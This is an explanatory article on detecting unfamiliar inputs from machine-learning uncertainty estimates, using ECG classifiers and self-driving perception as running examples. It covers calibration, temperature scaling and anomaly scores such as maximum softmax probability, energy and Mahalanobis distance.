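# Knowing When a Model Does Not Know: Anomaly Detection from Uncertainty Estimates in Medicine and Driving

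## What it means for a model to know that it does not know

Anomaly detection from uncertainty estimates is a group of methods for identifying inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. The model produces an uncertainty score with each answer, and the system around it treats a high score as a warning. Much of the research concerns hospitals and cars, where a wrong answer can injure someone. People in the field often describe the aim as a model that "knows what it doesn't know". The phrase is shorthand for a measurable property: uncertainty should be low on inputs like the training data and high on inputs unlike them.

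A classifier that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity, is trained on a fixed list of diagnoses, but a patient may have a condition that is not on the list. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* using PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second recordings with five broad labels, one for normal hearts and four for groups of disease. They removed one disease group from the training data but kept it in the test data, then did the same for each of the other three. A classifier trained without conduction disturbances (faults in how the electrical signal spreads through the heart) has no output for them, so it cannot give the right diagnosis even when the recording is perfectly clean.

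Cars sometimes encounter unexpected objects on the road. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats among the objects its method picked out in laser scans of real roads. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran standard models on scans with such objects in the road, the models tended to label the objects with high confidence as ordinary parts of the scene.

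### Why the answer is always a known class

Most classifiers end in the same piece of arithmetic. For an input x, the network computes one raw score per class, the logit ℓₖ(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y = k | x) = exp(ℓₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ(x))

The sum in the denominator runs over the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a car's vision system has only the classes vehicle, pedestrian and road, and it gives the armchair logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model outputs "vehicle" with 67% confidence, where confidence means the probability it assigns to the class it outputs.

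Suppose instead that the armchair matches none of the classes and the logits are −8, −9 and −10. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are the same as before. They don't show that the evidence is weak for every class. The exponential also magnifies small gaps, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 would give the armchair an 87% probability of being a vehicle. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

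In some medical classifiers, the probabilities don't have to sum to one. Patients can have several conditions at once, so the ECG classifiers of Ibrahim and colleagues compute a separate probability for each diagnosis, and these can all be low at the same time. That helps a little, but a disease missing from the list of diagnoses still has no output.

An extra output for "none of the above" is hard to train, because a network learns a class from examples and nobody can collect examples of everything outside the other classes. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the problem with a network that reads the digits in zip codes and is given a page with a bug splattered across it.

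### A requirement with two halves

A useful model has to be confident and correct on familiar inputs and show low confidence on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, put the first requirement more carefully. They say the model should report its own accuracy correctly, which allows for familiar inputs that are hard. A smudged trace of a known disease is familiar, but if the model gets such traces right only 60% of the time, its confidence should be 60%. This agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers is called calibration.

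Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A classifier that assigns 99% confidence to every answer is confident whenever it is correct, but it is just as confident about an unfamiliar input such as an armchair. A classifier that always spreads its probability evenly over all classes has low confidence on every unfamiliar ECG, but also on every familiar one. Huang and colleagues note that this useless model is even perfectly calibrated if the classes are equally common. With five classes, it is always 20% confident and is right 20% of the time.

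Both kinds of mistake have had consequences in real vehicles, though the published accounts do not link them to uncertainty estimates in particular. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. The same article reports that sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist, was the most common cause of injury among people testing autonomous cars.

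One common way to train a model to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add unfamiliar examples to the training data and penalise the model for being confident about them. This improves detection, but Huang and colleagues warn that it can also make the model too cautious on familiar inputs.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and the kinds of uncertainty

A familiar, or "in-distribution", input comes from the same source and conditions as the training data, such as another patient on the same hospital's machines with one of the listed diagnoses. An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD), input comes from a source, condition or class that the training data did not contain, such as the armchair.

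Unfamiliar inputs differ in whether any of the model's labels is correct. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, so every label the model can give is wrong. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that receives a picture of some other skin condition. Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data, but one of the known labels still fits. Rudner and Toner imagine a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter, where the label "pedestrian" still fits a person walking in the snow. An alarm is always justified under semantic shift but may be unnecessary under covariate shift, because the classifier may well have the right answer.

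Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs into near and far. An unlisted heart disease that resembles a listed one is near, while a chest X-ray sent by mistake to the skin-lesion classifier is far. These labels are rough, and there is no agreed distance at which near becomes far.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves and would remain even with unlimited training examples. If two heart conditions leave the same trace on a single-electrode monitor, more traces from that monitor will not help a model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A driving model trained on five examples of horse-drawn carts would do better with five thousand. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) gives a working test in which uncertainty is epistemic if it would disappear with more data, measured and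 labelled in the same way, and aleatoric otherwise.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, illustrate this with a die roll, which is random to anyone who sees only the table but predictable in principle to someone who tracks every force on the die. They class uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as epistemic because the doubt is about whether the model applies at all. More data of the old kind will not remove it, though, so a hospital with a new scanner typically needs images from that scanner. Haußmann et al. also caution that the method determines whether an uncertainty estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs, and that most methods guarantee calibrated estimates only for data like those used in training.

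### Scoring the detector

An anomaly score is a single number assigned to each input, higher when the input seems less familiar. The simplest score is 1 minus the confidence, which is 0.33 for the armchair described above. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold.

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two unfamiliar ECGs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four familiar ones scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The unfamiliar ECG scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

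Average precision (AP) is the share of alarms that are true, averaged over thresholds set at the score of each unfamiliar ECG. At the higher threshold, the only alarm is true, and at the lower one, two of three are, so the AP is 0.83. If the hospital had forty familiar patients instead of four, with ten at each of the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the AP would fall to 0.58 because ten false alarms would rank between the two true ones. AP is therefore the stricter measure when anomalies are rare.

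The gap between AUROC and average precision (AP) can be large. Hendrycks and Gimpel used confidence to find the mistakes of their digit classifier, which got 1.69% of its test images wrong. The AUROC was 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as AP, was 48%.

Papers define FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, in two opposite ways. Some count unfamiliar inputs as the positives. With ECGs, that means setting the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar recordings and reporting the share of familiar ones that trigger a false alarm. Others count familiar inputs as the positives, which means setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar ECGs pass and reporting the share of unfamiliar ones that also pass. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both definitions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use. One of their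 simulated detectors, with an AUROC of about 85%, has an FPR95 of 46% under the first definition and 80% under the second, calculated from the same scores. In work that labels every pixel of a road scene, unfamiliar pixels are typically the positives, according to the documentation of the software library TorchUncertainty (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.segmentation.seg_fpr95*). An FPR95 from a driving paper and one from an image-classification paper may therefore measure different mistakes.

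AUROC results also show that "near" and "far" are loose terms, because an input that looks far from the training data to a doctor or a driver need not be far for the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label parts of speech. As expected, their detector told tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80% but managed only 61% on blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. With the digit classifier, however, the detector separated digits from other handwritten characters at 96% but from one kind of random noise at only 90%, although no person would mistake noise for a digit.

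### Wrong, unfamiliar or merely rare

Research on this subject often conflates tasks that should have separate names. Error prediction is the task of judging whether the model's answer is wrong, while unfamiliarity detection is the task of judging whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on both in 2016. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate it, and the task has kept roughly that form since.

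The two questions can have opposite answers for the same patient. A classifier may misread a faint heart attack as normal on a familiar input, such as a trace from the machine it was trained for. It may also correctly read a trace from a new brand of electrode, which is an unfamiliar input. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers should evaluate the detection of wrong answers and of unfamiliar inputs under one protocol, as parts of the general problem of detecting failures. This is sensible for a clinic, since a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever caused it. But the tasks are still different, and a detector that is good at one may be poor at the other.

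Rare cases can still belong to known classes. If a training set of thousands includes forty examples of an uncommon arrhythmia, the right label exists, and ideally the classifier uses it. If the anomaly score rises simply because examples are few, patients with rare diseases will be left without an automatic answer most often. The word "anomaly" also has more than one meaning in this field. Many ECG researchers train a detector only on healthy hearts, so every disease counts as an anomaly. Ibrahim and colleagues treat both healthy traces and listed diseases as familiar and look only for what falls outside them.

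Some objects in driving data are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. Parking meters, utility boxes and lamps appear in the scenes that Nekrasov and colleagues used for training, but they had no training labels. Detectors react strongly to these objects. The researchers left them out of the scoring because it is hard to call a parking meter unknown when parking meters appear many times in the training scenes.

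### From input to action

Every method computes a score for the input, compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. In Dietterich's diagram, a gate beside the classifier passes on the classifier's answer if its estimated competence on that input is above the threshold, and otherwise rejects the input. The score can come from the classifier's own outputs or from a separate filter that examines the input, such as an ECG, before the classifier runs. Dietterich also suggests separate thresholds for the anomaly score and for the probability of the chosen class. The system would then reject an armchair as unfamiliar, and could also reject a half-hidden pedestrian that is familiar but that the classifier can't identify with enough confidence.

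The threshold matters as much as the score. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call it a safety-critical design choice and criticise the usual benchmarks, which often use a new threshold for each test set. A hospital has to choose one in advance, without knowing which unfamiliar patients will come.

A common response to high uncertainty is referral, also called abstention, in which the model withholds its answer and passes the case to a person or to a fallback, such as slowing the car down. Rejecting a case does not diagnose it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a rejected ECG may still be clinically relevant, so somebody has to look at it.

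## What calibration contributes to anomaly detection

If a hospital refers every ECG that its model answers with less than 90% confidence, it expects at least nine in ten of the remaining answers to be right. It can rely on that only if the model is calibrated. It is less obvious how much calibration helps detect unfamiliar inputs, because researchers usually measure and correct calibration on familiar data.

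### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Let Ŷ be the class the model outputs, Y the correct class and P̂ the model's confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A model is calibrated if, among all inputs it answers with confidence p, the share of correct answers is p. That share depends on the population of inputs, so a model can be calibrated for one hospital's patients and miscalibrated for another's.

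No test set has enough answers at each exact value of p to check this directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model reads 100 ECGs. It answers 60 of them with an average confidence of 95% and gets 51 right, which is 85%. It answers the other 40 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

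The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers went into one bin, the average confidence would be 83% and the accuracy 79%, so the ECE would be only 4 points. The overconfidence in one group would partly cancel the underconfidence in the other.

Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their time were badly calibrated. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design. They traced the problem partly to the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new images does not rise to match.

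### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction is temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished network with a single number, T:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on a held-out set of familiar inputs with known labels, and store the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by T, apply softmax, and compute the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Choose the T that makes this average smallest.
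4. In use, divide the logits of every new input by the same T before applying softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the armchair's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The model's probability for "vehicle" falls from 67% to 51%, but "vehicle" is still the answer, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest. For the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues, adjusting the temperature alone cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

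Fitting the temperature can go wrong on a small data set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out inputs, the best temperature is zero, which makes the network 100% confident in every answer. A hospital with only a few dozen labelled recordings could get a perfect score by luck. One simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

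Temperature scaling does little for detection, and with two classes it does nothing. Let d be the gap between the larger and the smaller logit. The confidence is then

1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Confidence increases with the gap d at every temperature. An ECG with a gap of 3 and another with a gap of 1 have confidences of 95% and 73% at T = 1, and 82% and 62% at T = 2. The first ECG ranks above the second in both cases, and any other pair also keeps its order. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same. A hospital could raise the same alarms as before by moving its threshold.

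With three or more classes the ranking can change, because confidence depends on more than one gap between logits. An input with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 73%, and one with logits 2, 0 and 0 has 79%. At T = 2 these become 62% and 58%, so the order reverses. But T is fitted only to match confidence to accuracy on familiar inputs, which gives no reason to expect the new order to be better at putting unfamiliar inputs last.

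A single temperature also can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of correction methods, notes that a miscalibrated model need not be uniformly overconfident or underconfident. For the 100 ECGs above, a higher temperature would correctly lower the confidence of the 95% answers, but it would also lower that of the 65% answers, which should go up.

More flexible corrections exist, but methods of this kind, which *CalArena* calls post-hoc, use only the model's output. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to both an armchair and a real van, any such method gives them the same corrected confidence. To tell them apart, the system needs other information about the input.

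### Why staying calibrated requires detection

There is still a good argument for treating calibration and anomaly detection together. Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 familiar ECGs with 95% confidence and gets 950 right, so it is calibrated. It then receives 100 ECGs from patients with a disease that is not on its list, and it answers all of them wrong, also with 95% confidence. Its accuracy has fallen to 950 out of 1,100, or 86.4%, while its confidence is still 95%, so it is no longer calibrated.

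The model could match its confidence to its accuracy again by lowering its confidence to 86.4% on every patient, but that would work only while one patient in eleven is unfamiliar. With 200 unfamiliar patients the accuracy would be 79.2%, and with none it would be 95%. The other solution is to stay at 95% on familiar patients and lower the confidence on unfamiliar ones, which works for any mix. So a model that stays calibrated while the mix of patients changes must give the two groups different confidences, and a detector can use that difference.

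The correct confidence for an unlisted disease is zero, since every available answer is wrong, but with five classes the largest softmax probability is never below 20%. If the classifier answered all 100 unfamiliar ECGs with 20% confidence, its ECE over the 1,100 patients would be 1.8 points, compared with 8.6 points when it answered them with 95% confidence.

The argument is weaker for covariate shift. If a classifier reads images from a new scanner as accurately as those from the old one, calibration requires it to stay confident, so low confidence cannot be used to detect the change of scanner.

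### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose two classifiers each sort the same 100 ECGs into two classes and get 80 right. Classifier A gives 80% confidence every time. Classifier B gives 100% confidence to 60 ECGs, all of which it classifies correctly, and 50% to the other 40, of which it classifies 20 correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated. Classifier A's confidence is useless for finding the mistakes because it is the same for every ECG, so its AUROC for error prediction is 0.5. Classifier B's mistakes are all among the 40 low-confidence ECGs, and its AUROC is 0.875.

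ECE is zero for both classifiers, so we need a second measure to distinguish them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. For the chosen class, the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Classifier A scores 0.16 and classifier B scores 0.10, where lower is better. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) reports the Brier score alongside ECE partly for this reason.

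Even classifier B's confidence is known to vary usefully only on familiar ECGs. Calibration is defined over a population, so inputs that never occur in that population do not affect it. If the model's confidence on all armchairs rose from 20% to 99.9%, its ECE on a test set without armchairs would not change. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that their training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution.

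In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) argue that the training loss does not control a network's output where there are almost no training examples, so the output there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### Networks with ReLU units far from the data

Mathematicians can describe how networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, extrapolate. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

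Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying all the values of any input by a growing factor t eventually moves it into one of the outermost regions, where it stays. This happens because the regions are convex and there are finitely many of them. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as t grows, so one logit pulls further and further ahead of the others unless two classes have exactly the same rate.

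Suppose a network has two classes, and scaling an input by a factor of t gives logits of 2t and t. The gap between them is t, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 73% at t = 1 to 99.995% at t = 10. For almost every starting input, the confidence approaches 100% as t grows without limit.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this. With T = 2, the gap is t/2 instead of t, so the confidence reaches 99.995% at t = 20 instead of t = 10. Hein and colleagues conclude that the architecture has to change for confidence to decrease far from the data. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples. Far from all of these examples, a radial basis function network's logits become nearly equal, and so do its probabilities.

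As the paper acknowledges, the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have minimum and maximum values. The researchers therefore also scaled up images of random noise until standard networks gave 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images, depending on the training data, still received a confidence above 95%.

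The result was milder on ordinary unfamiliar images than on scaled noise, which is an extreme case. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, had an average confidence of 95% on familiar photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85, but the network was far from calibrated on the house numbers, since it averaged 80% confidence and was always wrong.

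### Calibration when conditions change

Many experiments on calibration outside the training data use covariate shift, because the known labels remain correct and researchers can still measure accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median ECE across the distorted sets from 12.7% to 4.9%. At the upper quartile, where calibration was worse, ECE was 28.8% without correction, 18.0% with temperature scaling, and 11.0% with an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks.

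When the researchers randomly replaced some of the input values in a data set of online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 11.3%. They concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

Li and Hoiem used natural differences instead of artificial distortions. They trained one classifier to tell cats from dogs on some breeds and tested it on others. The error rate rose from 1.6% on familiar breeds to 9.5% on new ones, and the ECE rose from 1.0% to 7.8%. Temperature scaling only reduced the ECE on new breeds to 6.0%, because the temperature fitted to familiar breeds was too low for new ones.

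The two researchers also tried letting the temperature rise with a separate score for how novel each image looks. The fitting procedure usually gave this score a weight of zero because the held-out data contained too little novelty for it to learn how the score could help. The method worked well when they also fitted the weights on unfamiliar examples, but a hospital can't do that if it doesn't know in advance what its unfamiliar cases will be.

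*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older image classifiers with newer ones trained on much larger collections of images. The newer models were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%.

On distorted images, the newer models made more mistakes but their ECE fell. Much of this drop occurred because the models started out underconfident and their confidence then fell less than their accuracy, rather than because they were robust. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with 77% confidence, and fog then lowers its accuracy to 72% and its confidence to 70%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, even though confidence fell only half as much as accuracy. Correcting the initial underconfidence removes this offset.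 For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the highest.

The change did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted the same kinds of network to 10,015 images of skin lesions, then added distortions such as black corners and written characters. Calibration error again rose with classification error in both old and new designs. They suggest that the networks were robust on ImageNet because they had trained extensively on similar photographs, which a hospital usually can't match for its own images.

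In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 models under real changes in conditions, such as new mammography scanners, different sources of chest X-rays and different ways of staining tissue. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and using ensembles improved calibration further. For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the data used to correct its confidence scores. Methods designed for shifted data were not reliably better than simpler ones, and improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar images.

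This is useful evidence about how far to trust a model's answer after a scanner has been replaced, but only indirect evidence about anomaly detection, because every image in the scored tests fit one of the known labels. A model can have a low ECE on images from a new scanner and still be confident about a disease that was not in its training data.

### Calibrating "I do not know"

If every available label is wrong, the natural remedy is to add another one. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) object that the usual gate, which compares an anomaly score with a threshold, allows for no uncertainty in its decisions. It rejects an input just above the threshold even if the classifier can easily label it, and it lets an input just below the threshold receive an ordinary answer that doesn't reflect how uncertain the decision was.

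Their method turns the anomaly score into one more logit:

1. Compute the anomaly score for a held-out set of familiar inputs.
2. Take the 5% with the highest scores and relabel them "I do not know".
3. Fit a function that converts the anomaly score into an extra logit, choosing it so that softmax over the known classes plus the new one predicts these labels as well as possible.
4. In use, apply the same softmax to every new input.

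For the armchair, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, an extra logit of 3 would give "I do not know" a probability of 64% and reduce "vehicle" to 24%. For a real van with the same three logits but a low anomaly score, the extra logit might be −2, which would give "vehicle" 66% and "I do not know" 1%. A correction based only on the classifier's output could not distinguish the two objects, because their logits are the same, but the anomaly score can. The extra logit also means that the probabilities of the known classes no longer have to add up to 100%.

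Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested the method on ImageNet classifiers and counted any known label given to an unfamiliar image as an error. With an anomaly score based on the distance to the nearest familiar images, the method had an error rate of 51.1% on unfamiliar nature photographs, compared with 58.5% for the gate, and an ECE of 14.6%, compared with 19.6%. On distorted images of known classes, the method did slightly worse than the gate, with an error rate of 73.7% compared with 72.7%.

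The choice of anomaly score mattered much more. Joint calibration can make better use of a good score, but it can't replace one. Using the gate with a different score, based on the distance to the average of each class, gave an error rate of 16.5% on the same nature photographs but raised the error rate on familiar test images from 27.4% to 34.1%.

The extra logit also has to be large enough relative to the others to affect the output. If an input lies far from the data and a ReLU network gives it logits of 20, 10 and 0, an extra logit of 3 has almost no effect, and the system outputs "vehicle" with near certainty. A simple gate would have rejected the input. The paper identifies this case and suggests choosing an anomaly score that grows faster than the logits. Another weakness is that the "I do not know" examples are only the oddest familiar inputs, which may not resemble the unfamiliar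 ones that arrive later.

Huang and colleagues train a model for both calibration and anomaly detection. They penalize confidence on unfamiliar examples and gaps between confidence and accuracy on familiar ones. Because these penalties can conflict, they also train a selector that rejects inputs on which it expects the confidence to be wrong. The selector can therefore keep an ECG classified with a justified 55% confidence and reject one whose 95% confidence looks unjustified. In their experiments, combining both penalties with the selector gave the best results on familiar and unfamiliar images, provided that the selector could reject a large enough share of the inputs.

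## Anomaly scores from a single trained model

Among anomaly scores that can be used with a threshold or an extra "I do not know" logit, those from a single trained classifier take the least computation. They use the classifier's outputs (logits and probabilities) or internal features and leave its weights and answers unchanged. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 of these methods, many of which build on a few scores published between 2016 and 2022. Many papers reverse the sign of the scores below, so that a higher value means a more familiar input.

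### Confidence and entropy

The simplest score, 1 minus the confidence, usually goes by the name maximum softmax probability (MSP):

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's confidence in its predicted class as a baseline anomaly score. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes that fit none of its classes. This was far too high, but the network was usually even more confident on photographs of its own classes, so the AUROC was 95%.

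Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes, written here as pₖ:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a car's vision system gives one object probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another object 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The confidence is 60% for both, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second, because the remaining 40% is split between two classes instead of falling on one. With only two classes, entropy and confidence always produce the same ranking. Even with more classes, the difference can be small. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a measure equivalent to entropy, its results were close to those from confidence.

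Ordinary entropy barely changes once a model is very confident. Generalised entropy (GEN), a refinement from 2023, magnifies these small differences by adding up pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ over the most probable classes, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. With γ = 0.1, a class with probability 99% adds 0.63 and a class with probability 99.9% adds 0.50. Each adds 0.01 or less to ordinary entropy.

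### Maximum logit and energy

Confidence and entropy both come after softmax, so they ignore the overall level of the logits. The maximum logit score, −maxₖ ℓₖ(x), keeps that level, and so does the energy score:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ(x))

Suppose a familiar van has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and an unfamiliar armchair has logits of 4, −4 and −5. In both cases, the largest logit leads the others by 8 and 9, so the confidence is

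1 / (1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹) = 99.95%

The entropies are also equal, but the energies are about −10 for the van and −4 for the armchair, so a threshold of −7 would raise an alarm only for the armchair. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a CIFAR-10 network. A familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 100% and 99%, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

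Energy and maximum logit are closely related, since

E(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ(x) + log(confidence)

When confidence is near 100%, its logarithm is near zero, so the two scores are almost equal. With 1,000 classes, they never differ by more than log 1,000 (about 6.9).

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because confidence is misleading when many classes look alike. For example, a classifier that recognises a dog but can't choose between two breeds might output logits of 12, 12 and 0, which give a confidence of 50%. An unknown object with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a confidence of 94%, so a detector based on confidence would rank the dog as more anomalous. The maximum logit method uses the negative of the largest logit as the anomaly score, so the dog scores −12 and the unknown object scores −4, which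 correctly ranks the unknown object as more anomalous.

With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, confidence and maximum logit had almost the same average AUROC, 90.1% and 90.2%. With a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, using maximum logit instead of confidence raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of that gain came from one set of artificial images of blobs. On photographs of scene types missing from the training data, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

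Maximum logit also suits classifiers that compute a separate probability for each label, as many ECG models do. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier, trained on everyday photographs, the AUROC fell by 19.6%.

Energy improved detection more clearly at a fixed threshold than in the overall ranking. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images passed. Replacing confidence with energy cut the share of unfamiliar images that also passed from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC for house numbers fell slightly.

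One argument for using energy as an anomaly score is that it tracks how common an input is, because training tends to lower the energy of familiar examples. But the training loss does not require this. If "vehicle" is the correct class, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same loss as logits of 4, −4 and −5, even though their energies differ by 6.

Far from the training data, energy can fail in the same way as confidence. In the earlier ReLU network example, scaling an input by t gave logits of 2t and t. The energy falls from −2.3 at t = 1 to −20 at t = 10, so the input looks more familiar as it moves further from the data.

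Energy can also miss ambiguous inputs. If a half-hidden pedestrian has logits of 10, 10 and 1, the energy is −10.7, lower than the van's, even though the model's confidence is only 50%. *VOLTA* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off, since many methods that beat confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs are worse at detecting wrong answers on familiar ones. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for the anomaly score and the confidence, as Dietterich suggests.

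### Distance to the class centres

Just before the logits, a network computes a longer list of numbers known as the feature vector. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it has 2,048 entries. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this vector is a better place to look for anomalies than the softmax output. An input can be far from all the training data and also far from any boundary between classes, in which case the model is confident about it. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the data directly:

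1. Run the training data through the network and store each feature vector φ(x).
2. Compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class centres and how they vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class centre, adjusted for this variation, and keep the smallest.

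M(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Imagine an ECG classifier with two features. One reflects the height of the trace and has a variance of 9, and the other reflects the width of each beat and has a variance of 1. The nearest class centre is at (0, 0), and the features are uncorrelated. A tall trace at (3, 0) and a trace with wide beats at (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre in a straight line. Their Mahalanobis scores are

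tall trace: 3²/9 + 0²/1 = 1
wide beats: 0²/9 + 3²/1 = 9

The shift in height adds little to the score because familiar traces vary a lot in height. If tall traces usually had wide beats, the covariance matrix would account for that too, and a tall trace with narrow beats would score high even if neither its height nor its beat width was unusual alone.

Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, they detected 32% of the house numbers using the network's confidence and 55% using the basic Mahalanobis score. Detection rose to 96% when they combined scores from several layers and slightly altered each input to lower its score, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. Much of the improvement therefore came from these two additions, which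 have their own settings.

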